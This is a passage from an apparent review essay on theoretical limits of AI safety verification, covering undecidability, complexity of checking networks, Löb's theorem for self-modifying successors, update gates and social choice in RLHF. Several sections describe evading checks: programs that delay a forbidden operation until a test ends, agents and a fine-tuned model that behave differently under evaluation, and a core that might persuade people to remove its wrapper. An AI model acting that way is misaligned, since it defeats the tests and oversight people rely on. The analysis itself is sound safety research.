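Pérez-Acle also tried the construction on eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker simulated the program for the whole limit and was right every time. The other seven were faster. One simulated only half of the limit, and another searched the code for the forbidden operation. All seven were wrong about their own version of C at every limit. With a limit of 1,024 steps, the checker that stopped halfway finished after 513, and its version of C performed the forbidden operation at step 515.

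The theorem rules out only a fast checker that gives a correct verdict on every program. A gatekeeper can still use a fast checker that sometimes returns "don't know". It can also run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation. This takes about as much computation as running the program normally.

### Random programs and designed ones

The budget theorem does not establish how often a fast checker fails on programs that nobody designed to defeat it. To measure this, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine with three registers, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. The checker ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if it had not yet performed the forbidden operation.

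| Length of test (steps) | Unsafe programs that passed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0% of the shortest programs, rising to 30.2% of the longest |
| 16 | Up to 2.9% |
| 32 | Up to 0.2% |
| 64 | Two programs in total |
| 128 or more | None |

At every program length, the median unsafe program performed the operation by step 6, and the slowest program of all took 123 steps.

Longer tests don't help with every rule. The confidentiality rule requires a program to publish the same sequence whichever secret it receives. Tests of 64 steps or more wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, and making the tests longer did not reduce this. Every program still wrongly rejected at 4,096 steps publishes the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one run is ahead of the other whenever the test stops.

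A program can easily pass a safety test of known length by delaying the forbidden operation until the test ends. On Pérez-Acle's machine, a program that first counts down from 2,047 performs the operation at step 4,097, just after the longest test ends.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty arises with adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This seems right for random programs, but they are a poor guide to real software. Pérez-Acle partly concedes this by saying that the simulations don't estimate how deployed agents behave. Programmers deliberately write delays and long loops, such as a routine that runs at the end of each month, but random programs seldom contain a delay or long loop that works. A test that catches every unsafe random program in 128 steps could therefore do much worse on ordinary code, even if nobody is trying to fool it.

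### Worst-case results for neural networks

Complexity theorists study how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every yes answer has a proof that is quick to check, and in coNP if every no answer has one. Deciding whether a policy (a rule that turns inputs into actions) is safe on every input is in coNP, because a single harmful input proves that it is not.

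*The Alignment Trap* proves that this problem is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in coNP. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with L variables is a tautology, which is a formula that is true for all values of its variables. Given any such formula, we can build a policy that reads L bits as the values of the variables, acts safely if they make the formula true and does harm otherwise. The policy is safe on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology. A fast verifier for policies would therefore give us a fast way to recognise tautologies, which most complexity theorists believe doesn't exist.

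*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects similar results about neural networks. Katz and colleagues studied networks made of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They showed in 2017 that deciding whether any input violates a property is NP-complete, even for simple properties. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function and easy to check, but n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. For a simplified kind of transformer, the design behind most language models, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved in 2026 that verification is EXPSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. No fast method exists for problems that hard, and this has been proved without assuming any conjecture.

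Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, applies this line of work to alignment. Deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property over its full range of inputs is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for feedforward networks, which pass each input once through a fixed series of layers, and undecidable for Turing-complete systems. The full range of inputs matters because whether a network gives an acceptable output for one particular input can be checked with a single run, even though that question is also non-trivial.

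All of these results concern the worst case. They show that any method that is right about every network or policy will be very slow on some of them, but they don't show that it will be slow on the one a company wants to release. For example, the policy in the coNP proof is hard to check because the proof builds a hard formula into it. Engineers might instead design networks that are easy to check, or use a verifier that is sound but sometimes returns no answer. Großmann accepts that restricted systems can be easier to verify, but defends worst-case analysis as appropriate for anyone who asks for a general guarantee.

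*The Alignment Trap* goes further and argues that the worst case is the relevant one for advanced AI, because a capable system with bad objectives will search for edge cases. This is a good reason to worry about rare harmful inputs, but it doesn't show that verification will be slow. The complexity results depend on the choice of network, and a system that is good at finding harmful inputs isn't necessarily hard to check.

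### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita has a different reply to the finiteness objection. It is aimed at Melo and colleagues, who argue that restricting AI to finite designs that always halt avoids the undecidability of alignment. The reply relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can confirm exactly those statements of first-order logic that are true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a group of computers and the connections that link them.

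The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, we can write a statement that describes a complete run of M as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each square of the tape. The statement requires that the first row is M's starting position, that each later row follows from the previous one by M's rules, and that M has stopped in some row. Some finite grid fits this description exactly when M stops, so the negation of the statement is true in every finite structure exactly when M never stops. An algorithm that could confirm every statement that is true in all finite structures could then confirm, for every machine that never stops, that it never stops, which is impossible.

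This changes nothing for someone who wants to certify one machine. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the question is decidable for a single fixed structure, though in the worst case it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Like the problems above, this is a problem of computing resources, and it would exist without Trakhtenbrot's theorem.

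The theorem is more relevant to someone who wants to certify a design at every possible size, such as a communication protocol for any number of agents. Even then, it only rules out a method that works for every design and every requirement. Some statements about all finite structures are very easy to prove, such as that every nonempty finite queue has someone at the front.

Gumbau Mezquita thinks certifying one structure is not enough because a system that modifies itself might turn into a different one. But if people can limit the system to m bits of memory, it can turn into only finitely many structures, and the question is decidable again. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is a barrier only if the system's size is unbounded, which might be true of a system that can acquire more hardware.

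Gumbau Mezquita sums up the static results as a trilemma, in which no verifier for highly expressive systems can be sound, complete and tractable (fast enough to use) all at once. As with containment, completeness is usually the easiest of the three to give up.

### What passing a test establishes

Developers mostly check large AI systems by testing them on a finite number of inputs. *The Alignment Trap* proves that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and is catastrophically unsafe on an input outside the set. The proof describes such a policy. The theorem is true, but the same holds for tests of brakes or medicines, and people still learn a lot from those.

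Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a version for AI systems that can respond to clues that a test is under way. The proof assumes that the evaluator sees only finitely many interactions, and that two possible systems behave identically in those interactions but differently elsewhere. Both systems then produce the same test results with the same probabilities, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart. This conclusion adds very little to the assumption that such a pair exists, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. Its importance depends on whether such pairs are realistic.

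One of Santos-Grueiro's examples is a simulation in which an agent has to cross a 10 × 10 grid containing lava. In the tests, the safe bridge always has blue guard rails. In deployment, it has them only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes the safe path if it detects enough guard rails and a risky shortcut if it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

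Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one label when its instructions signalled an evaluation and another when they signalled deployment. It did this perfectly on new prompts when the instructions were worded as in training. When Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the instructions, the model printed neither label about two thirds of the time, and otherwise nearly always printed the evaluation label, even when the instructions described deployment. Training a model to behave differently under test is therefore easy, but in this case the difference depended on the exact wording.

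Another result in the same paper suggests a remedy, which is to limit the information the system receives about whether it is being tested or deployed. If I is the amount of that information and the two settings are equally likely, the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most √(2I). If tests are indistinguishable from real use, I is zero and the system must behave the same way in both. The bound is weak for rare behaviour, though. For it to guarantee a difference below one in a million, I would have to be less than 5 × 10⁻¹³.

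If the tests are a random sample of real use, passing them gives a statistical guarantee. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of queries. The probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than 5% if p is greater than about 3/n. So n tests with no failures give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. A thousand tests without a failure give a bound of 0.3%, and a million give a bound of three in a million. At that rate, a system would fail about 3,000 times in a billion queries.

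This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so testing avoids having to check exponentially many of them. *The Alignment Trap* seems to overlook this when it lists a tolerance of one failure in a billion among the requirements that are intractable to verify. Its theorem covers only tolerances smaller than the lowest possible failure rate above zero. For a policy with 100 input bits, where all inputs are equally likely, that rate is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is far smaller than one in a billion. Three billion random tests without a failure would be enough to establish the one-in-a-billion tolerance with 95% confidence, and running that many tests is expensive but possible.

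The statistical guarantee holds only if the system doesn't change after the tests, future queries resemble the sample, and the testers can recognise a failure. Testers can also stage rare emergencies instead of waiting for them. This is a better way to find failures, but the results are no longer a random sample of real use, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply to them.

### Training that makes bad outputs rarer

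A language model chooses its response at random, with some responses more probable than others. Much safety training works by changing these probabilities. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) calls training support-preserving if every response that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. The definition covers common methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its responses, as long as the method doesn't set any response's probability to exactly zero.

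Their first theorem is that support-preserving training cannot eliminate harmful responses. Training multiplies the probability of each harmful response by some factor, and the total probability of a harmful response after training is the sum of these products. If the old probabilities and the factors are all greater than zero, so is the sum.

Suppose a model gives a harmful response to one query in a thousand, and training makes such responses a million times rarer, so the new rate is one in a billion. Over a billion queries we should expect one harmful response, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. If training had made them only 100,000 times rarer, we should expect ten. Großmann makes the general point that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough for a system that people use millions of times.

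But the theorem sets no minimum for the new rate. If training reduced it to one in 10³⁰, harmful responses would still be possible, but the chance of seeing any in a billion queries would be about one in 10²¹. So the theorem alone gives us little reason to worry, and Dutt and colleagues say they are not claiming that alignment is impossible or that existing systems are inevitably unsafe. Developers can also set some probabilities to exactly zero, for instance by blocking every output that a judge function rejects. Filters in general are less dependable. Großmann cites proofs that, for some models, no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful requests or outputs from harmless ones.

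In practice, it matters how low the rate is, but this is hard to measure. Some users look for queries that produce harmful responses, and the rate for those queries may be much higher than the average. Even for the average, by the 3/n rule, confirming a rate of at most one in a billion would take about three billion queries without a failure, three times as many as the model answers in the example.

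## Systems that rewrite themselves or build successors

A proof or test of an AI system applies to the version examined, and some systems now produce new versions of themselves. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues discuss coding agents that edit their own code and build on edited versions selected by benchmark score. They point out that a version's score may not reflect its potential for further improvement.

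Each version of a system could extend a safety guarantee to the next by proving that its successor is safe before handing over control. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described how Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, hinders such proofs, and they named the problem the Löbian obstacle.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. T can express the statement "T proves φ" for any statement φ. By Löb's theorem (1955), T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ. Since a consistent theory cannot prove every φ, T cannot prove all of these conditionals, which together would express the reliability of its own proofs.

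The proof uses a statement L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Such self-referring statements exist for the same reason that programs can use their own code. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".

1. We reason inside T. If T proves L, then T proves "if T proves L, then φ". It also proves "T proves L", because it can check the proof of L. So T proves φ.
2. By our supposition, φ follows. We have shown in T that if T proves L, then φ. But this is L itself, so T proves L.
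3. T can check this proof too, so it proves "T proves L". Combining this with step 2, T proves φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the theorem implies that T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why an agent can't vouch for its equal

Suppose an agent A acts only when it has found a proof in T that the action is safe. It is considering building B, a faster agent that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Before building B, A has to prove that everything B does will be safe.

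A can prove that B takes only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that such an action b is safe, A also needs the step "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this step only if it can prove directly that b is safe. So A would have to prove each of B's possible actions safe, which is the work it wanted B to do.

Even so, B never does anything unsafe if everything T proves is true. A already relies on T whenever it acts, but A can't prove that relying on T is justified.

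A can get around this by giving B a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The last agent can't approve another like itself, so the chain ends after three handovers.

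A designer who wants a thousand handovers can start with T₁₀₀₀. The designer could instead start with a theory that contains all the Tₙ, but the first successor must then use some particular Tₙ, which again fixes the number of handovers left. Each successor also uses a weaker theory than its predecessor, even if it runs faster. For example, T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, but T₀ does not.

### Ways around the obstacle

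An agent could avoid the obstacle by predicting all of its successor's actions, but it can't do this if the successor is smarter, because an agent that could predict the successor in detail would already be as smart. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle. The agent therefore has to reason about a smarter successor abstractly, which Fallenstein and Soares call Vingean reflection. They doubt that real agents would rely entirely on formal proofs, but consider proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Their contribution here is a requirement for solutions, which the chain of weaker theories meets only for a limited number of steps.

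Another idea is to trust only short proofs. For any particular statement φ and length k, T can prove "if T has a proof of φ with at most k symbols, then φ" by checking every candidate proof. If one of them proves φ, then T proves φ, and if none does, T can prove that none does. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with k, so this is impractical for proofs of realistic length.

A bounded form of Löb's theorem, due to Andrew Critch, limits how far anyone can shorten the process. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses the theorem constructively, applying it to a program that cooperates with another program only if it finds a proof, of length at most k, that the other will cooperate. When two copies meet and k is large enough, both find a proof and cooperate. This works because a proof that the programs will cooperate causes them to cooperate.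 But proving that an action is safe doesn't make it safe, so the same argument doesn't give A a reason to trust B. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests settling for approximate trust in a successor over a limited horizon.

Agents could also reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but positive results came later. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves several for agents that maximise expected utility. Here, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self. The first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at the start. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, any plan that includes self-modification does as well as some plan without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify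 itself. But this agent has no later decisions to trust, because it has already made them all.

The same is harder to prove for an agent that makes decisions one at a time. Suppose such an agent chooses twice between a green button and a red one, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. If the agent thinks its other self has less than a one-in-three chance of pressing green, it will press red. It would then do better to rewrite itself to always press green.

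Demski and colleagues have to assume that problems like this don't arise. Their most realistic theorem also assumes that each modification changes only one response, and that the agent can judge how good its later choice will be before knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. These assumptions are strong, and they describe their results as sketches. A theorem of this kind also shows only that an agent will keep its goals, whether or not those goals are good.

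Logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, may eventually allow weaker assumptions. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, so that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit them indefinitely. It handles some of the self-reference that these theorems need. But the probabilities it assigns early on can be almost arbitrary, and Demski and colleagues report that logical induction doesn't yet support a good version of their decision theory. They have conjectures about what to add, but no theorem.

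### Gumbau Mezquita's dynamic theorem

The Löbian obstacle limits what an agent can prove about its successor. Gumbau Mezquita asks if any algorithm could predict whether a safety property will survive a system's next change. The paper represents self-modification as a computable function Φ that maps any program's code to the code of its next version. Programs with the same behaviour must have next versions with the same behaviour, and the paper classifies behaviours as acceptable or unacceptable.

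The theorem also assumes that a program that never answers anything is unacceptable both before and after the change, and that at least one acceptable program becomes unacceptable. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the change preserves its status. This follows from Rice's theorem, because whether a program keeps its status depends only on its behaviour, and the silent program keeps its status while the program that becomes unacceptable does not.

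The first of Gumbau Mezquita's two conclusions is that no algorithm can decide whether a program's next version will be acceptable, even if we know that the current one is. The paper's own example shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, a program is acceptable if it answers every input, and Φ turns every program into one that answers no input except possibly 0. So if we know that the current version is acceptable, we also know, without any calculation, that the next one won't be.

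The conclusion does hold for some other kinds of change. Suppose a program is allowed to print A or B but never C, and the change replaces every B with C. Now take a program that receives a number n and prints B if some computation M stops within n steps and A otherwise. This program is acceptable now, but its next version is acceptable only if M never stops.

The second conclusion is that only a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing can have a lasting certification. Gumbau Mezquita classes such systems as narrow rather than general, so we would have to choose between generality and a lasting guarantee. This is a much stronger claim, and it has a fairly simple counterexample.

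### A changing core inside a fixed check

Consider a system with two parts, a core that can rewrite itself in any way and a wrapper that it can't alter. For each input, the wrapper does the following:

1. It runs the core for at most a fixed number of steps.
2. If the core has produced an output, the wrapper runs a judge function on it. The judge always finishes within a fixed time.
3. It releases the output if the judge approves it. Otherwise it releases a standard refusal, which the judge always approves.

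The system releases only outputs that the judge approves. The proof doesn't depend on how the core works, so it covers every version of the system. It also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because it doesn't require trusting the core's reasoning. The guarantee holds even if the system's behaviour never stops changing. For instance, version n might answer the first n questions on an infinite list and refuse the rest.

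The example is consistent with the theorem. No acceptable program with this wrapper ever becomes unacceptable, so the theorem's second assumption fails for these systems. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem doesn't apply if Φ is restricted to a small, fixed set of transformations, but adds that this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. The wrapper limits the core's time and blocks whatever the judge rejects, but it allows every possible rewrite of the core.

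If a system counts as fully general only when it can also rewrite its wrapper, then the claim that we must choose between generality and lasting certification is true almost by definition, because no safeguard is certain to last in a system that is free to remove it.

Another theorem in the same paper extends the limits of finite tests to changing systems, which can pass the tests at every stage and still be unsafe throughout. The wrapper avoids this weakness because it checks every input that arrives. It also releases nothing until the check is complete, so no new version acts unchecked.

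The example assumes a good deal:

- People can write a fast judge function whose approval means that an output is acceptable. If the judge makes mistakes, a capable core may find them.
- The core affects the world only through outputs that the judge sees. It can't tamper with the hardware or persuade someone to remove the wrapper.
- Refusing is always acceptable, which would be false for a system that is flying a plane.
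- Harm doesn't build up from outputs that are each harmless on their own, or else the judge also takes account of earlier outputs.

These are serious assumptions about engineering and about our ability to specify what we want, but none of them requires the core to stop changing. One commenter on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* favours research on a related arrangement, in which the learning algorithm has a "fixed meta level" but the AI itself could still become very powerful.

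### Checking updates instead of outputs

Developers could instead use a gate that checks each new version once, before it replaces the old one. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject every other update. As in Pérez-Acle's budget theorem, for any such gate there is an update that runs the gate on itself and makes the verdict wrong. Hiding the gate's code makes this update harder to find, but it still exists. The result also holds for randomized gates that must be right with probability at least two thirds on every update. It doesn't cover gates that consult people.

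As with the other undecidability results, a time limit removes the problem, provided the gate also checks only a limited number of proposals. But the gate then compares versions only by their performance within the limit, and a series of improvements by this measure can still make a system worse.

Suppose that a system solves ten tasks correctly, but so slowly that it times out on all of them in a benchmark and scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough to pass one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its benchmark score has risen to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen to 5. The gate measured the benchmark score correctly each time, and no deception was involved. Moser and colleagues note that an occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

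Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies gates that decide, with some statistical error, which updates a self-improving system may adopt. Over an endless series of updates, the total risk stays finite only if the gate becomes stricter. When safe and unsafe updates look similar, a stricter gate also rejects more of the safe ones. Scrivens proves that if the chance of accepting an unsafe update at the nth update falls in proportion to 1/nᵖ, with p greater than 1, the expected number of safe updates accepted is also finite. The proof doesn't cover some schedules on which the risk falls more slowly.

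The effect is large even over a limited period. Suppose the gate's measurements of safe and unsafe updates follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. A gate that accepts only one in a million unsafe updates can then accept at most about 87 in a million safe ones.

A gate that accepts only updates proven safe avoids this limit. One of Scrivens's designs starts from parameters already known to be safe. If we know the safety margin and the maximum rate at which behaviour changes with the parameters, we can calculate a distance within which every change is safe. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this method accepted 35.2% of safe updates. Its guarantee that no unsafe update would pass relied on an estimate of that maximum rate. A system could accept endless updates without moving far from where it started, so the number of accepted updates may be a poor measure of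 how much it has improved.

These results all assume that the gate stays in place. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a system that revises its own improvement process may relax the criteria for accepting updates, so any guarantees would have to be established again.

### Who supervises the supervisor?

If no simple checker is good enough, a second advanced AI could supervise the first, with a third supervising the second. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this regress never ends. A supervisor that can examine only part of a system's behaviour will miss violations elsewhere, while one that can represent all of it must be able to run any program and so, according to the paper, is itself a general AI that needs supervision. However many supervisors are added, nobody has certified that the top one will keep working correctly.

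The theorem's weak point is its assumption that every supervisor rewrites itself in a way that can turn acceptable behaviour into unacceptable behaviour. The paper argues that supervisors must be able to run any program, but an ordinary interpreter can do that and stay unchanged for decades. The tower could therefore end with a supervisor that never changes. By Rice's theorem, this supervisor couldn't classify every system correctly, but it could reject whatever it can't show to be safe. The argument does work against a plan in which every supervisor keeps rewriting itself without restriction.

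### Error correction and stable goals

In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman are much more optimistic about stability. They argue that advanced AI could let institutions pursue the same goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years, though they note that those goals could be bad. The AI they have in mind can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They expect that people could align such systems given enough time and effort, which is a large assumption.

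The argument starts with digital storage. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its goals, compares them regularly and restores any bit on which one copy disagrees with the other two. If each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between comparisons, and the copies fail independently, the chance that the majority is wrong about a given bit is about three in a trillion. With five copies, it is about one in 10¹⁷. If the copies are kept far apart, only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

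But keeping a description of a goal intact is not enough to keep a system pursuing it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". An AI system has to learn about the world, and if its goals aren't cleanly separated from the rest of its thinking, learning might change them. They propose several precautions:

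- The institution frequently resets its systems to versions that it has tested thoroughly.
- For important decisions, it starts up several fresh copies of the original system, gives them the facts in different ways and compares their judgements.
- Systems that have learned less, and so had less chance to drift, supervise those that have learned more.
- If some argument or piece of information reliably causes drift, the institution keeps its systems away from it.

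They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift in this way. But each precaution has limits. A majority vote removes random drift, but it won't help if the same argument persuades every copy. Constant resets would prevent drift, but a system has to remember enough to do its job. In the extreme case, the institution would have to halt progress in philosophy or technology, which few people would want.

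This argument and Gumbau Mezquita's theorem differ in what they allow the system to change. The theorem's Φ can turn an acceptable program into an unacceptable one, whereas Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution keeps its original goals and tested versions where later versions can't alter them, and that it can always go back to them. Error correction doesn't account for the difference, because the theorem already assumes that the computer makes no mistakes and that each version turns into exactly the next one that Φ specifies. Finnveden and colleagues also require only a high probability that one carefully designed institution stays stable, which is much weaker than requiring an algorithm to be right about every program.

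## Whether human values can be stated, combined and learned

The wrapper around a self-modifying system is useful only if people can write a judge function that captures what they want. Most of the theorems so far assume such a function is available. Other theorems concern whether human values can be stated, combined and learned, and they would still hold if we could verify any program instantly.

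### Arrow's theorem

Suppose people disagree about how an AI system should behave, and we want to combine their rankings of the options into one ranking for the group. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for doing this meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, gives them as follows:

- **Consensus.** If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
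- **Independence.** The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, and not on what anyone thinks of a third option.
- **Transitivity.** If x is at least as high as y in the group ranking, and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z.
- **No dictator.** There is no one person whose preferences always become the group's.

With three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions for every possible set of individual rankings.

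Majority voting does not always produce a transitive ranking. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are deciding whether an AI assistant should answer medical questions fully, answer them with a warning, or refuse.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Answer | Warn | Refuse |
| Ben | Warn | Refuse | Answer |
| Cara | Refuse | Answer | Warn |

Ann and Cara prefer answering to warning, Ann and Ben prefer warning to refusing, and Ben and Cara prefer refusing to answering. Whichever of the three the assistant does, two of the three people would prefer that it did something else.

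Any other rule that treats all people alike and all options alike also fails. By independence, such a rule's result for a pair of options depends only on how the votes split, and all three pairs split 2–1. If the majority's choice wins each pair, we get the cycle above, and if the minority's choice wins, we get the same cycle backwards. The rule could instead treat every 2–1 split as a tie. But suppose Ben changes his ranking to match Ann's, and Cara keeps hers. Refusing then ties with both answering and warning, so by transitivity answering ties with warning. This breaks the consensus condition, because all three people prefer answering to warning. Arrow's theorem is stronger because it replaces equal treatment with the much weaker requirement that nobody is a dictator.

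Mishra applies the theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers need a rule for combining different people's judgements and the choice of rule can change the result. In Mishra's example, 30% of people rank three outputs in the order 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 has the most first choices, but output 1 wins a runoff between the top two by 55% to 45%. (Mishra's text swaps these two winners.) The majority preferences also form a cycle, since 75% prefer output 2 to output 3 and 70% prefer output 3 to output 1. Mishra recommends that developers publish the rule they use, which seems sensible whatever one thinks of the theorem.

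Mishra also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which shows that the consensus condition can conflict with letting at least two people each have the final say on some private matter. Sen's example has one copy of a risqué novel and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides about his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, even though both would prefer Prude to read it instead.

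Mishra concludes from this that any AI trained on human feedback will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension", but this doesn't follow, because Sen's theorem shows only that private rights and consensus conflict for some sets of preferences. Mishra's own example, in which two people rank statements about whether a political party is fascist, contains no conflict, because one of the statements satisfies every condition. The conflict also arises only when people have preferences about each other's private choices, and a developer could ignore those preferences.

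### Escapes from Arrow's theorem

Many voting systems give up independence, which can produce slightly odd results but is hardly a disaster. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, output 2 in Mishra's example beats output 1 by an average of 1.2 points to 0.85. If everyone moved output 3 to the bottom of their ranking, output 1 would beat output 2 by 1.55 to 1.45, although nobody had changed their mind about those two.

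Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to ask people how strongly they feel, which rankings don't show. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara score each option from 0 to 10.

| | Answer | Warn | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Cara | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 19 | 11 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the totals can't form a cycle, and warning clearly wins. However, the scores have to mean the same thing for different people. If Cara's feelings were twice as strong as her scores suggest, refusing would win with 21 points, and she also has a reason to exaggerate how strongly she feels.

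*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) follows this approach and looks for the model parameters that maximise total welfare. It proves that, in a setting with linear preferences, this is a linear optimisation problem, which is well understood. So obtaining comparable scores may be harder than doing the calculation.

A model can also choose at random. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends a system that, according to work by Brandl and Brandt, is the only probabilistic one to satisfy Arrow's conditions. It sets the probability of each output so that no single output beats the mix on average. For Mishra's rankings, it picks output 1 50% of the time, output 2 40% and output 3 10%. The drawback is that people get output 3 one time in ten, even though three quarters of them prefer output 2.

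Arrow's theorem also assumes that a rule must work for every possible set of rankings, and real preferences may be more orderly. Warning is a compromise between answering and refusing, but Cara ranks it last. If nobody ranked the compromise last, majority voting could not produce a cycle. More generally, if the options lie on a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal, the median person's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote. This works for a question such as how cautious an assistant should be, but is less likely to work for questions with several dimensions.

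*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) restricts the possible results instead of the preferences. In its framework, developers see a sample of people's opinions on a sample of issues, and the model can produce only certain combinations of answers. If every issue is a yes-or-no question, developers can use a form of majority voting that chooses the combination that agrees with the most sampled votes. With a large enough sample, this combination is very likely to be close to the best available one for the whole population. More flexible models need larger samples.

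But the best available combination may still overrule a majority. We can treat the medical example as three yes-or-no issues, one for each pair of options. Each issue has a two-thirds majority, but any consistent ranking must overrule at least one of these majorities. The best rankings overrule only one and agree with 5/9 of the votes, compared with the 6/9 that following all three majorities would give.

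For issues with three or more outcomes, Qiu proves a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem that allows for sampling. The ranking "x above y" counts as always available if, whenever the model can produce a combination with y above x, it can also produce the same combination with those two swapped. The impossibility holds if some issue has a cycle of three or more rankings that are all always available, such as "x above y", "y above z" and "z above x". Qiu shows that a satisfactory rule exists in at least some cases without such cycles, but whether one exists in all of them is an open question.

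### Principles that conflict

These escapes don't help if one person's principles conflict with each other. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because they might be able to compare different people's preferences. Eckersley is more worried about theorems in population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. The simplest of these, by Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles. Suppose a life with welfare 100 is excellent and a life with welfare 1, 2 or 3 is barely worth living.

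1. Population A has a million people with welfare 100. We raise them all to 101 and add a billion people with welfare 1. Making everyone better off and adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse, so the new population, A+, is at least as good as A.
2. Population B has as many people as A+, all with welfare 2. It has a higher total and a higher average, and it is perfectly equal, so it is at least as good as A+.
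3. Population B+ has the same number of people, all with welfare 3. Everyone is better off than in B, so B+ is better than B.
4. Some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living, however large. If A is such a population, A is at least as good as B+.

Together these imply that A is better than itself. (The exact principles guarantee only that some numbers of people produce this contradiction, not these particular ones.) So no consistent ranking of populations satisfies all four principles, even if only one person's opinion counts. Learning the ranking from human feedback doesn't solve the problem, because any objective function that scores each outcome produces a consistent ranking, which must violate at least one principle.

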